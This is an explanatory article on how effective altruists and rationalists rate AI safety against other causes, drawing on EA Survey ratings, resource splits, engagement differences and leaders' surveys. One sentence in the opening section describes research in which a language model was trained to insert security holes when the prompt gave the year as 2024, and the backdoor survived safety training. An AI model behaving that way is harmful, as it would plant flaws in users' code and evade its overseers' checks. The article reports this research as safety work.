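# How effective altruists and rationalists rate AI safety as a priority: what the surveys show

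## The communities, the question and the surveys

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to try to find out what helps others most, and then try to do it. Some give a tenth of their income to charity, and some choose a career by how much good they expect to do in it. The rationalist community is a looser group, gathered around the website LessWrong and related blogs, whose members try to reason and forecast better. Both communities have given unusual attention to the possibility that advanced AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. They have surveyed themselves for more than a decade, and many of the questions concern that danger and how much effort should go into reducing it.

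Effective altruism took shape between about 2007 and 2013, initially focusing on global poverty. Two former hedge-fund analysts, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, set up GiveWell in 2007 to find the charities that do the most good per dollar. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to such charities. *Perils of maximising good*, an interview by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation within the movement, describes Ord as perhaps the main force behind effective altruism in those years.

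LessWrong launched in 2009 and hosted a long series of essays on reasoning that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, had written for the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky had already co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and he wrote the essays partly so that more people would think clearly enough to take the danger from AI seriously. AI risk was therefore a rationalist concern from the start. Effective altruists came to it by comparing problems. Anyone who asks which problem is biggest will eventually consider the ones that could end civilisation, especially if they give weight to future generations. Ord, too, went from working on global poverty to writing *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk.

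The two communities have always shared members. According to Longterm Wiki, 31% of respondents to the 2014 EA Survey had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong, though that number probably depends a good deal on where the organisers advertised the survey. In LessWrong's own census ten years later, 26% of those who answered the question called themselves effective altruists, 31% said "sorta" and 43% said no. The last figure is reason enough to consider the two groups separately when reading the results.

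AI safety is research, policy work and advocacy intended to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. In one technical experiment, published in 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The hidden behaviour survived standard safety training. Policy work includes drafting laws and trying to get them passed. A law California adopted in 2025, for example, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Advocates address the public. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at one such event, a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky.

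These kinds of work have different supporters. A commenter who reanalysed the data behind *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* found that respondents' support for policy, outreach and technical projects fell into three fairly distinct clusters. A person who says "AI safety should get more money" may have only one of these kinds of work in mind.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

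Effective altruists usually compare cause areas (broad problems such as AI risk, global health or animal welfare) on three properties. Importance, also called scale, is how much good solving the problem would do. Tractability is how much of the problem a given increase in effort would solve. Neglectedness is how little effort the problem already receives. According to 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving created the framework, and 80,000 Hours developed it further with staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

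What a donor wants to know is how much good the next dollar will do, given what others already spend. Multiplying three ratios gives the answer, as set out in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*:

$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}} = \underbrace{\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{\% of problem solved}}}_{\text{importance}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\text{\% of problem solved}}{\text{\% increase in resources}}}_{\text{tractability}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\text{\% increase in resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}}_{\text{neglectedness}}$$

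Here is a case with invented numbers. Solving some problem completely would save 1 million lives, so each percentage point is worth 10,000 lives. The world spends $50 million a year on it, and doubling that would solve 2% of it, or 0.02% for each 1% increase in spending. One extra dollar is a 0.000002% increase. Then 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.000002 = 0.0004 lives per dollar, or one life for every $2,500. (This treats progress as a straight line between the present budget and double the budget. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, in which case the first dollars do more and a life costs about $1,740.)

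Solving a second problem would save only 100,000 lives, but doubling its budget would solve 20% of it, which makes it ten times as tractable as the first. Its budget is already $500 million, so doubling it would save one life for every $25,000 spent. An extra dollar therefore saves ten times as many lives on the first problem, entirely because that problem is more neglected, since the differences in importance and tractability cancel out.

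They can also cancel within one person's estimate. Someone who thinks the first problem is ten times as important as I've just supposed, but a tenth as tractable, will also arrive at $2,500.

 

80,000 Hours scores problems on logarithmic scales that span eight orders of magnitude for importance, six for neglectedness and four for tractability. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* puts the practical range for tractability at two or three orders of magnitude. It assumes that each doubling of effort solves about the same further share of a problem. A problem ten times less tractable than normal would then need ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase in effort, to make the progress that one doubling makes on a normal problem, and few problems seem that intractable. On this view, people who disagree about AI safety should mostly disagree about its importance and neglectedness.

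That conclusion is less certain for AI than for most problems. *ITN 201*, a LessWrong post on misuses of the framework, treats the framework as reliable for narrow problems of a similar kind, such as malaria and diabetes, but much less reliable for broad or speculative ones. A line of work may be able to solve only part of a problem. The post's example is technical alignment research (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), which might not bring the risk from rogue AI close to zero no matter how much of it is done. People can also easily inflate the result by counting every possible AI disaster when judging importance but only self-described safety researchers when judging neglectedness.

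The formula has no separate term for urgency, meaning how much one loses by acting later. The EA Forum user jackchang110 (2023) proposed adding one in *Should we consider "urgency" as a factor of cause prioritization?*, arguing that work on animal welfare could wait in a way that work on AI safety could not. A commenter, Pablo, replied that the units would then be wrong, since the three existing ratios already multiply to good done per dollar. Another commenter, Charlie Guthmann, suggested letting the factors change with time, which seems a better way to account for urgency.

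A third commenter quoted Ord's advice in *The Precipice* to favour work on risks that are "soon, sudden, and sharp", meaning near, fast-moving and unlikely to give warning shots. A distant risk is less neglected than it looks, because more people will probably work on it before it arrives. It is also less tractable for now, because work done today is more likely to be misdirected. In the invented example, if spending on the first problem grows tenfold within a decade, a dollar now raises that spending by ten times as large a percentage as a dollar will then.

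Waiting can still be right for some work. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* describes competing considerations, including nearsightedness (people see poorly what a far-off problem will require), which favours working later, and growth (building up a field takes time), which favours starting early. For AI, much of this depends on a person's timeline, their estimate of when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the work humans do) will arrive.

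### What the surveys measure

Most survey organisers ask only for an overall priority. In the 2024 EA Survey, for instance, respondents rated each cause on a five-step scale from no resources to top priority. Such a rating could reflect any mixture of the three factors, and it concerns how all resources should be divided rather than where the next dollar should go. A reader who wants the factors separately has to infer importance from questions about the probability of catastrophe, urgency from questions about timelines, and tractability from questions about particular projects.

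The probability of catastrophe is the easiest of these to misread. A respondent who gives a high number may think the problem is enormous and worth working on, or may think it is nearly hopeless. Partly for this reason, the survey behind *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* had two questions, one about catastrophe from too little technical safety research and one about catastrophe from AI systems that do not do what their deployers intended. Someone who expects disaster even after a huge research effort could give a lower probability for the first than for the second.

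Six kinds of survey supply most of the evidence. The same research team has run the largest survey of effective altruists since 2014, according to Rethink Priorities' *2024 version of the EA Survey*. Among rationalists, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and wrote its predecessor Slate Star Codex, started the LessWrong census and others took it over, according to *The LessWrong Community Census*. Alexander's reader survey is much bigger, with 5,975 responses in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025). Leaders answer surveys at closed meetings, such as the one in Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*. Forum polls are more informal. For example, in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026) put the same questions to a panel of 14 alignment researchers and to anyone who happened to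 see the poll.

| Survey family | Organiser | Years | Respondents | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA Survey | Rethink Priorities | Most years, 2014–2024 | About 2,000 to 3,500 in recent rounds | Open link, spread by EA websites, newsletters and local groups |
| LessWrong census | Scott Alexander, later volunteers | 2009–2025, with gaps | 61 to 3,083; 279 in 2024 | Open post on LessWrong, sometimes advertised elsewhere |
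| Astral Codex Ten survey | Scott Alexander | Most years, 2014–2025 | About 5,500 to 8,200 since 2017 | Blog post and email to subscribers |
| Leaders' surveys | Rethink Priorities with partners, or the meeting's hosts | 2024 and 2026, among others | 25 in 2024; 59 in 2026 | Attendees of invitation-only meetings |
| Surveys of AI safety researchers | Individual researchers and firms | Occasional | Dozens to hundreds | Often direct messages to chosen teams |
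| Forum polls | Any forum user | Irregular | Varies widely | Any reader who sees the post |

### Who answers

The EA Survey, the LessWrong census, the Astral Codex Ten survey and the forum polls rely on open invitations, so their respondents are self-selected and their answers may not match those of the whole group. A large sample does not fix this. Suppose a community has 20,000 members and half of them would put AI safety first. If 20% of that half fill in the survey but only 10% of the other half do, the organisers get 3,000 responses, two-thirds of which put AI safety first. The textbook margin of error is under two percentage points, but the actual error is about 17. A community ten times the size would yield 30,000 responses and a smaller margin of error, but the result would still be two-thirds. A random sample of 100 members, all of whom replied, would usually be more accurate.

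There is no list of effective altruists from which to draw a random sample, so survey organisers advertise for respondents. *Please take the EA Survey 2024* (2024) included a link for sharing the survey and offered a $1,000 prize for one respondent to donate. *2023 Survey Results* (Screwtape, 2024) describes how responses to the LessWrong census rose and fell as the census-taker advertised it in one place after another. In the following year's census, 27% of respondents said they had written a post that reached the site's front page, and the share among LessWrong's readers in general must be far lower.

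The EA Survey's sampling can be partly checked. Rethink Priorities' *Demographics* grouped the 2020 respondents by the link they had followed to the survey and compared how many in each group rated a long-term cause (such as AI risk, biosecurity or nuclear war) at least as high as any other. The share was 57% among people who came through the EA Forum and 25% among those from Giving What We Can, though the second group had only 37 people, so chance alone could move its figure by about 14 points. Every other route fell between 45% and 56%, so "about half" looks fairly reliable for that year, whichever route brought in the most people. The share was 46% among respondents who declined to hear about future surveys and 53% among the keenest. If people who never answer are like people who answer reluctantly, the true share was probably a little below the 51% in the full sample. These comparisons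 can't show the views of people who never saw any of the links.

Invitation-only surveys also have a selection problem, because who is invited and who attends can skew the results. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* pointed out that people who worry about present-day AI harms and doubt that AGI is near tend to call themselves AI ethicists, and would be unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. The selection is clearer in the Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed. Before the event began, the median respondent put the chance of AI causing extinction or severe disempowerment at 50% if development goes ahead unimpeded.

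Surveys that recruit respondents differently can also produce conflicting results. In the comments on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, its defenders argued that the respondents were nearly all highly engaged effective altruists but were lukewarm about longtermism, the view that effects on the very long-term future matter most or nearly so. A critic answered with EA Survey data from more than 500 employees of EA organisations and more than 800 people doing direct work, who leaned towards longtermism. The EA Survey's larger numbers make a fluke unlikely, but they don't establish which survey reached the more typical employees.

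## How effective altruists rate AI risk against other causes

The EA Survey has measured priorities in three ways. Respondents rate each cause on a scale, which gives both an average rating and a count of how many people gave the cause the highest rating. In some years respondents have also divided the movement's resources among causes by percentage. In the 2024 survey, AI risk tied for first place by average rating and received the most top ratings, while the resource question had no separate category for it.

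People can give AI risk and global health the same high rating, so ratings reveal little about which cause they would put first. Counting only top ratings leaves out everyone who considers AI the second most important problem. Asking people to divide resources makes them choose between causes, but the results depend heavily on how the organisers drew the categories.

Respondents have used nearly the same five-step scale since 2015. The steps are "no resources", some resources but not a priority, significant resources but less than the top priorities, near-top priority, and "top priority". Analysts number the steps 1 to 5 and take the mean. This treats the distance from "none" to "some" as equal to the distance from "near-top" to "top", though respondents may not have seen it that way. The steps also don't correspond to particular sums of money.

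### The 2024 ratings

In the latest EA Survey with published results, around 70% of respondents rated AI risks a top or near-top priority, and around 70% rated global health and poverty that highly (Ballan, *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*). The survey opened on 9 December 2024 to anyone who broadly identified with effective altruism or had any involvement with the community, "however loosely" (*Please take the EA Survey 2024*). Of the 2,078 people in the sample, between 1,795 and 1,877 rated each cause.

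| Cause | Top priority | Near-top priority | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risks | 35% | about 35% | about 70% |
| Global health and poverty | 30% | about 40% | about 70% |
| Biosecurity | 15% | 47% | 62% |
| Animal welfare | 21% | about 34% | about 55% |
| Climate change | not given | not given | 35% |
| Mental health | 5% | 14% | 19% |

(The near-top figures for AI risks, global health and animal welfare come from subtraction, so they could be off by a point or two.)

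The first two rows show how the same answers can produce a tie on one measure and a lead on another. Suppose "about 70%" is exactly 70% for both causes. The top two steps then contribute 0.35 × 5 + 0.35 × 4 = 3.15 points to the average for AI, and 0.30 × 5 + 0.40 × 4 = 3.10 points to the average for global health. If the other 30% of respondents treated the two causes alike, with a mean of 2.5, say, the averages come out at 3.90 and 3.85. The survey team calls this a tie, which seems right, because a gap of 0.05 could easily be chance even in a random sample of this size. The lead of five percentage points in top ratings is harder to put down to chance, which would rarely produce a gap of more than about four. (The sample isn't random, so this only rules out one kind of error.)

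In the 2024 survey, AI risk had about as many strong supporters as global health, and a somewhat larger share of its supporters gave it the highest rating than did supporters of global health. The survey can therefore support both the claim that AI safety is effective altruists' top cause and the claim that it is level with global health.

Biosecurity had a higher average rating than animal welfare, and more respondents rated it near-top or above, but animal welfare received more top ratings. Most respondents thought biosecurity matters a great deal, though few thought it matters most. About a fifth gave animal welfare the top rating, while some 45% rated it below near-top. Opinion was even more divided on climate change, which 35% rated near-top or top and 38% would give no resources or only some.

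At least half of the respondents wanted significant resources or more for every cause in this table, including mental health, so a cause's low place doesn't mean that most respondents rejected it. Every cause, including AI risk, also had a few respondents who would give it nothing.

### How many causes can be "top"

The percentages of respondents who gave each cause in the table the top rating add up to 106%, even without counting climate change, nuclear security or the other causes on the list. Some respondents must therefore have given the top rating to more than one cause.

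The option for a top priority carried the instruction "Please choose one", but respondents could still choose it for several causes. Rethink Charity, which published the 2019 results, found that 278 (16.5%) of the 1,687 respondents who gave at least one cause the top rating gave it to several. Another 346 people rated causes without calling any the top priority. A count of top ratings therefore includes some people more than once and leaves others out.

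Because respondents could name no top priority or more than one, a percentage of "top priority" answers is unclear unless the report says what it is a percentage of. In a group of 100 respondents with roughly the 2019 proportions, 17 would name no top priority, 69 would name one and 14 would name two, making 97 top ratings in all. If a cause received 30 of those ratings, that would be 30% of respondents, 31% of top ratings and 36% of the people who named any top priority. Rethink Charity charted the share of top ratings in 2019, whereas the 2024 percentages are shares of respondents.

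The 2022 survey gives a better idea of the overlap. The team took the highest rating each respondent had given to any cause, even if it was only "near-top", and checked which causes had received it. They classed AI risk, biosecurity, nuclear risk and similar causes as longtermist, and global poverty and mental health as neartermist. Of the respondents, 63.6% gave their highest rating to a longtermist cause and 46.8% gave it to a neartermist one. Both figures include the roughly 26% who did both. That leaves 37.6% who favoured only longtermist causes and 21% who favoured only neartermist ones. The rest gave their highest rating to something else, such as animal welfare.

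In 2019 the organisers also asked people to choose one of five broad causes. Of the 2,024 who answered, 40.8% chose "Long Term Future / Catastrophic and Existential Risk Reduction", more than chose global poverty. But when the same people rated specific causes, global poverty had the highest average rating and the most top ratings. AI risk had the third most top ratings, just behind climate change.

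The two results are consistent because the longer list split supporters of the long-term option among AI, biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks. Together, those four causes received nearly as many top ratings as global poverty. In the forced choice, 85% of those who had rated AI risk top chose the long-term option, as did 55% of those who had rated biosecurity top and 46% of those who had rated climate change top. The 40.8% is therefore a poor estimate of how many effective altruists put AI first in 2019, and the true share was probably much lower.

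### Dividing the resources

In 2024 the team asked what percentage of EA's resources should go to each of four categories. According to Ballan, the averages were 36.6% for near-term causes focused on humans, 35.0% for longtermist causes, 24.3% for near-term causes focused on animals and 10.0% for everything else.

Those figures sum to 105.9%. The team explains that it calculated each average only from people who filled in that category, so anyone who left "other" blank was excluded from the "other" average instead of counting as a zero. If everyone filled in the three main categories, those averages leave 4.1% for other causes. Because people who filled in "other" gave it 10.0% on average, about 41% of people would have to have filled it in, which is plausible. Shrinking all four averages in proportion instead puts the longtermist share at 33% and the near-term human share at 34.6%. The two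 shares are nearly equal with or without this adjustment.

The longtermist 35% covers more than AI safety. The full label was "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)", so it also included engineered pandemics, nuclear war and any other work meant to improve the distant future. Some AI safety money might instead belong under near-term human causes, because a person who expects dangerous AI within ten years can want to prevent it purely for the sake of people alive today.

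A reader raised this last point with the survey team, who answered that people who rated AI risk highly gave almost twice as much to the longtermist category and less to the near-term ones. So most supporters of AI safety seem to have counted it under longtermism, though the comparison can't show how many counted it under both.

For a figure on AI alone one has to go back to a smaller survey, which the team ran between December 2023 and January 2024 as a supplement to the 2022 round. About 600 people took part, and not all of them answered every question. The average split was:

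| Cause | Average share of resources |
|---|---|
| Global health and development | 29.7% |
| AI risks | 23.2% |
| Farmed animal welfare | 18.7% |
| Existential risks other than AI | 16.0% |
| Wild animal welfare | 5.1% |
| Other causes | 7.3% |

AI received about 59% of the money that went to existential risks. If the same proportion held within the longtermist category a year later, AI safety's share of the 2024 total would be about 21%. This estimate is rough because the two surveys had different respondents and categories, but it is probably much closer to the true share than 35%.

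The order of causes again depends on how they are grouped. AI comes second in the table, but farmed and wild animals together get 23.8%, slightly more than AI, though the gap is too small to say which ranks higher. The averages also don't show how much individuals differ. The team estimated from a statistical model that about half of members would give global health their largest share, or tie it for largest, compared with 37% for AI risk. In 2024, every category had a few respondents who wanted it to get everything and some who wanted it to get nothing.

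The team compared the supplement's results with an estimate of the movement's actual spending in 2019. Respondents wanted a smaller share for global health than it had been getting and a larger one for AI. Taken literally, this means they wanted to move money towards AI on the margin. But the spending estimate was four years old by then, and respondents describing an ideal split didn't have to consider whether anyone could spend the money well at short notice.

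### The trend since 2015

Global poverty had a clear lead in 2015, but its average rating fell steadily over the next five years while the rating for AI risk rose. In the 2020 survey, global poverty was still significantly ahead of every other cause, and AI risk and research on cause prioritisation shared second place.

By late 2022 the gap had almost gone. For that survey the team compared causes in pairs, using a method that doesn't treat the five steps as equal. It scored each respondent 1 for rating the first cause higher, 0.5 for rating them the same and 0 for rating the first lower, then averaged the scores, so 0.5 means neither cause is ahead. Global poverty, AI risk and biosecurity all scored close to 0.5 against one another. In 2024 AI risk had also drawn level on the simple average, while biosecurity had fallen back.

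Rethink Charity reported the 2019 results in enough detail to compare how many people rated each cause near-top or top, though it gave only a range for most causes.

| Cause | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Global poverty (later "global health and poverty") | 62% | about 70% |
| AI risk | 44–49% | about 70% |
| Biosecurity | 44–49% | 62% |
| Animal welfare | 34–49% | about 55% |
| Climate change | 44–49% | 35% |
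| Mental health | 22–29% | 19% |

AI risk gained more than 20 points in five years. Global health lost none on this measure, so AI risk caught up entirely through its own growth. Climate change received slightly more top ratings than AI risk in 2019, but by 2024 its average rating had fallen to the lowest on record.

Some of these differences may come from changes in the questions. The 2019 survey used the label "Global Poverty", and a tenth of the respondents who wrote in a cause of their own wanted global health listed separately, so adding "health" to the label could have raised its support a little. Climate change appeared as "environmentalism" until 2017, and the organisers split the far future into finer categories in 2018. Midway through the 2024 survey, a reader complained under *Please take the EA Survey 2024* that the mental health option might mean looking after the mental health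 of effective altruists themselves, and the organisers added a note that it did not. Its rating may have fallen partly because some people had previously read it that way.

AI risk has always been on the list under much the same name, so changes in wording are unlikely to explain its rise.

### Explanations for the trend

According to the survey team, ratings for most causes peaked in 2020 and have fallen since, except those for AI risk and animal welfare. The team suggested that the pandemic, the war in Ukraine, the world economy and the large sums then available to EA projects contributed to the peak. It pointed to FTX to explain the decline. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's biggest donors until the exchange collapsed in November 2022.

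Some of this can't be right as stated. *Effective Altruism Survey*, an index of the survey posts on the EA Forum, dates the call for responses to the 2020 survey to 11 November 2020, 15 months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The team's accounts also conflict. Its write-up of the 2022 results described a large rise in nuclear security's rating between 2020 and 2022, but its write-up of the 2024 results said the rating fell from 2020 onwards. A peak in 2022 would fit the timing of the war much better.

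The share of people calling biosecurity the top cause was 4% in 2018 and 2019 and 6% in late 2020, when Covid had dominated the news for most of a year. By 2024 it was 15%. (The earliest figures may use a different denominator, but that wouldn't account for a difference this large.) If the pandemic made effective altruists care more about biosecurity, it did so slowly. It is an even weaker explanation for the rise in AI's rating, because it should have helped biosecurity first, and AI's rating went up before, during and after the pandemic.

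The collapse of FTX can't explain a decline that began in 2020, since the organisers announced the 2022 survey on 31 October, less than two weeks before the exchange filed for bankruptcy. It could explain changes between 2022 and 2024. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes a movement that grew steadily until 2022 and then suffered badly from the collapse. The number of people answering the survey fell by about 40% between those two rounds. With less money available, people might well have become more selective about which causes they rated highly. But FTX's charitable fund had concentrated on the long-term future, including AI, and the rating for AI risk rose, when it should have been among the first to fall if the loss of that money had lowered ratings directly.

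Changes in recruitment may account for much of the general rise and fall. In the 2022 data, newer members of the movement gave higher ratings to nearly every cause, with animal welfare the main exception. An influx of newcomers would therefore raise most of the averages without anyone changing their mind, and a drop in recruitment would lower them. This would explain why the ratings for animal welfare didn't fall with the others, but the continued rise in the ratings for AI risk needs another explanation.

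One possibility is that the respondents are different people. The team tried to match about 3,200 people from the 2022 survey with the 2024 responses, and found only about 730 of them. Assuming the matching missed nobody who changed or withheld their email address, roughly two-thirds of the 2024 respondents had not answered in 2022. The mix of people was already changing before then. Respondents who described themselves as highly engaged with effective altruism, who tend to favour AI more, grew from 44% of the sample in 2019 to 55% in 2022. That must have raised the average rating for AI somewhat, but it can't explain the whole increase, because the rating also rose among the less engaged over those years.

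People also change their minds. In 2019, 42% of respondents said they now prioritised a different cause from the one they had started with. Among the switchers who named their old cause, 57% had moved away from global poverty, and a small majority of all switchers chose the long-term future when forced to pick one area. Rethink Charity's figures rely on memory, and people who had switched causes and then left the movement were much less likely to answer. Still, switching on that scale in one direction would be enough to move the averages noticeably over several years.

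The survey team didn't list progress in AI among its explanations, though it is an obvious candidate. The timing only partly supports it. AI risk had already closed most of the gap with global poverty by the survey of November and December 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November of that year, too late to explain most of that change. But effective altruists may have been following earlier AI systems more closely than most people were.

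### Since 2024

No EA Survey results seem to have come out since the 2024 round. The newest posts in *Effective Altruism Survey* concern that round, and the team published its figures on causes only in December 2025. Davis, kierangreig and colleagues (2025), in *Rethink Priorities*, review that organisation's work for the year and list surveys on public attitudes to AI and public awareness of effective altruism, but no new survey of the movement. Earlier in 2025, the team had said it planned a smaller survey for later that year and a full one in 2026. Lack of money may be one reason for the gaps, as Rethink Priorities had to appeal for donations to run the 2024 round, and a grant from the EA Infrastructure Fund covered half of the cost.

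The latest ratings are two years old and predate autumn 2026, when members of the Trump administration attacked effective altruists as AI alarmists. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, a reply from within the movement, Olvera (2026) argues that outsiders are judging the movement by its loudest minority, the people who expect AI to kill everyone.

In the 2024 survey, about 70% of respondents rated AI risk a near-top or top priority. About 70% also rated global health and poverty that highly, so at least about 40% must have rated both causes that way. These ratings don't show how many respondents expect an AI disaster, because a person can rate AI risk the top priority while thinking that disaster is unlikely.

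## How priorities change with involvement and leadership

The EA Survey's average ratings give the same weight to someone who has read a few articles about effective altruism as to someone who runs an EA organisation. Equal weighting is probably right for an event organiser who wants to know what newcomers hope to hear about, but a donor who treats the ratings as evidence about which problem matters most may prefer the views of people who have spent years on the question.

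Todd (2020), who worked at 80,000 Hours, argued in *New data suggests the leaders priorities represent the core* for giving committed members more weight. Todd thought it was reasonable to design things like the EA Global conferences around the priorities of the 2,000 or so most engaged people. Commenters objected that those people might be the most engaged partly because they already agreed with the organisations running the movement. Judging between these views requires knowing how and why involved members differ from the rest.

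### High and low engagement

Since 2019, EA Survey respondents have placed themselves on a five-point scale of engagement. The survey team gives examples for each step above "no engagement":

- Mild: spending about five hours on 80,000 Hours' website.
- Moderate: subscribing to its podcast, or going regularly to a local group's events.
- Considerable: attending an EA Global conference, applying for career coaching or organising a meetup.
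- High: perhaps helping to lead a group or working at an EA-aligned organisation.

Analysts usually call the top two steps "high engagement" and the other three "low engagement".

In the 2024 survey, highly engaged respondents gave longtermist causes 38.9% of EA's resources on average, and less engaged respondents gave them 29.7%. Highly engaged respondents gave near-term causes focused on humans 29.6%, and less engaged respondents gave them 45.8%. The other characteristics the team examined, including age, gender and ethnicity, were at most marginally related to how people divided the resources.

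Highly engaged members would give near-term human causes a share 16 points smaller than other members would, but would give longtermist causes a share only 9 points larger. Most of the remaining 7 points probably went to animals, since engagement made no difference to the share for "other" causes. Highly engaged members therefore differ from the rest mainly in wanting less for causes like global health, and only part of that reduction goes to AI safety.

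Together with these figures, the overall averages of 35.0% for longtermist causes and 36.6% for near-term human ones imply that about 57% of respondents were highly engaged. The proportion in the movement as a whole is almost certainly lower, because committed members are more likely to fill in a long survey about it. If only 20% of respondents were highly engaged and each group gave the same answers, longtermist causes would average about 32% and near-term human causes about 43%, so the near-tie depends on who is in the sample.

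The split was sharper in people's highest ratings in 2022. *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) reports that 47% of highly engaged respondents gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes and 13% only to neartermist ones, compared with 26% and 31% of less engaged respondents. AI risk had the highest average rating of any cause among the highly engaged. But when a smaller group was asked a year later to divide resources among causes, highly engaged members, like other members, gave the largest share to global health. They gave more to AI and farmed animals than other members did, but not enough to change the order.

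Engagement is also a poor predictor of any one person's priorities. Rethink Charity tried to predict the 2019 respondents' priorities from their engagement in EA groups and activities, their politics, their diet and other characteristics, and its models explained between 2% and 15% of the variation.

A commenter on Elsey and Moss's results objected that the engagement scale can class people who favour global health as less engaged even if they are just as committed, because they often donate, or work outside EA organisations. Moss agreed that engagement is not the same as commitment, but replied that respondents who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge also leaned towards longtermist causes. The pledge is a promise to donate, so the pattern can't come entirely from counting jobs and conferences.

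### Three explanations for the gap

People may change their minds as they get involved, because they meet colleagues who worry about AI, read the arguments and come to agree. If this explains most of the gap, the same individuals should move from global health towards AI over the years, and highly engaged people should be more likely to have switched.

People who disagree with the focus on AI may leave the movement or stay on its edge. This could explain the difference in priorities even if nobody changed their mind. If so, we would expect former members to mention the focus on AI as a reason for leaving, and global health supporters to leave at a higher rate than AI supporters who joined in the same year.

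People who already worry about AI may get more involved because many of the movement's jobs, grants and career advice are in that field. If so, the gap should appear even among people who have just joined, before anyone has had much time to persuade them or put them off.

The 2019 survey has the best evidence that people change their minds. Of those who chose the long-term future when forced to pick one broad cause, 55% had switched causes since joining, compared with 16% of those who chose global poverty. Highly engaged respondents were also more likely to have switched. Since 40.8% of everyone chose the long-term future, about 22% of all respondents had switched causes and now chose it. More than half of its support came from people who remembered once putting something else first. (A few of them may have moved from one long-term cause to another.)

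Some people may switch priorities without changing their beliefs. In the discussion of Todd's post, one commenter suspected that others would count them as a convert to longtermism, although the commenter had stayed fairly agnostic and put the community's preferences above their own. The commenter also thought some people might have felt they had to seem longtermist to keep their access to the community.

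In Rethink Charity's model, people coached by 80,000 Hours were 15 percentage points more likely to choose the long-term future, with a margin of error of about 8 points. The coaches may have persuaded them, or people who wanted to work on AI may have been more eager to apply.

There is some evidence that people leave effective altruism over its choice of causes. In 2019, 18% of respondents said their interest in the movement had fallen over the past year. Among those who explained why, about 12% mentioned a mismatch between their own causes and the movement's, the second most common reason after being too busy. They made up only about 2% of all respondents, but people who had left were unlikely to answer the survey. *Updates on community health survey results* (2024) reports a later survey in which 22% of people who gave a reason for being dissatisfied with the movement named its choice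 of causes as a very important one, and 16% named too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism. These people were dissatisfied but hadn't necessarily left.

The 2020 data support the idea that people with longtermist views get involved more readily. Among respondents who joined in the same year, the more engaged were more longtermist, and priorities were more clearly related to engagement than to time in the movement. If persuasion took years and explained the whole gap between more and less engaged respondents, time should have mattered more.

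*Have EA priorities changed over time*, a 2017 analysis, found that newcomers were less keen on global poverty than veterans were in the 2015 survey, but keener in the 2017 survey. So newcomers have not always arrived caring about poverty and moved on to AI later.

Comparing one round of the survey with the next can't separate these explanations. Suppose 50 highly engaged respondents favour global health and 50 favour AI, and in the next round 40% favour global health and 60% favour AI. That could happen because ten people switched from global health to AI, 17 global health supporters left, or 25 AI supporters joined. The number of respondents would be different in each case, but it also depends on how widely the organisers advertise, so it can't be used to tell which had happened.

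To separate the effect of people changing their minds from the effect of people leaving, the survey team would need to follow the same people over time. It has made a start by matching about 730 respondents between 2022 and 2024. With those records it could see how individuals' ratings changed, and whether the people who didn't return in 2024 had cared more about global health in 2022 than those who did, though some of them will have just missed the survey. So many people report having switched that changes of mind must explain a fair part of the gap, but the differences among people who joined at the same time suggest that they don't explain all of it. For now, it is much harder to say how much is due to people leaving.

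### The views of leaders

Since 2016 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs EA Global, has held meetings for some of the people who shape the movement's direction. These were called the EA Leaders Forum and later the Meta Coordination Forum ("meta" is the movement's word for work on building and steering effective altruism itself). Before or during several of the meetings, attendees said how they would divide EA's resources over the following five years.

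Gertler (2019), in *EA Leaders Forum*, reports answers from 33 of the 56 people who received the 2019 survey. In August 2023, 41 of 45 invitees replied, and 38 of them answered the question about causes. Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 attendees in 2024. The table compares their averages with those of ordinary members.

| Group | Long-term causes | Near-term, humans | Near-term, animals |
|---|---|---|---|
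| Leaders, 2019 | 54% | about 11% | about 13% |
| Leaders, 2023 | 74% | 14% | 12% |
| Leaders, 2024 | 45% | 23% | 24% |
| Highly engaged members, 2024 | 39% | 30% | not given |
| Less engaged members, 2024 | 30% | 46% | not given |

In 2019 the leaders also gave 20% to meta work, which had no category of its own in the 2023 question. The years are easier to compare without meta work and "other" causes. Long-term causes got 70% of the remainder in 2019, 74% in 2023 and 49% in 2024.

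A fall of 25 points in one year is too large to attribute to chance, even with so few respondents. The most likely explanation is that different people attended, since the organisers chose the 2024 attendees with a particular focus on EA's branding and on funding decisions. Some leaders may also have changed their minds, but we can't tell how many from the averages.

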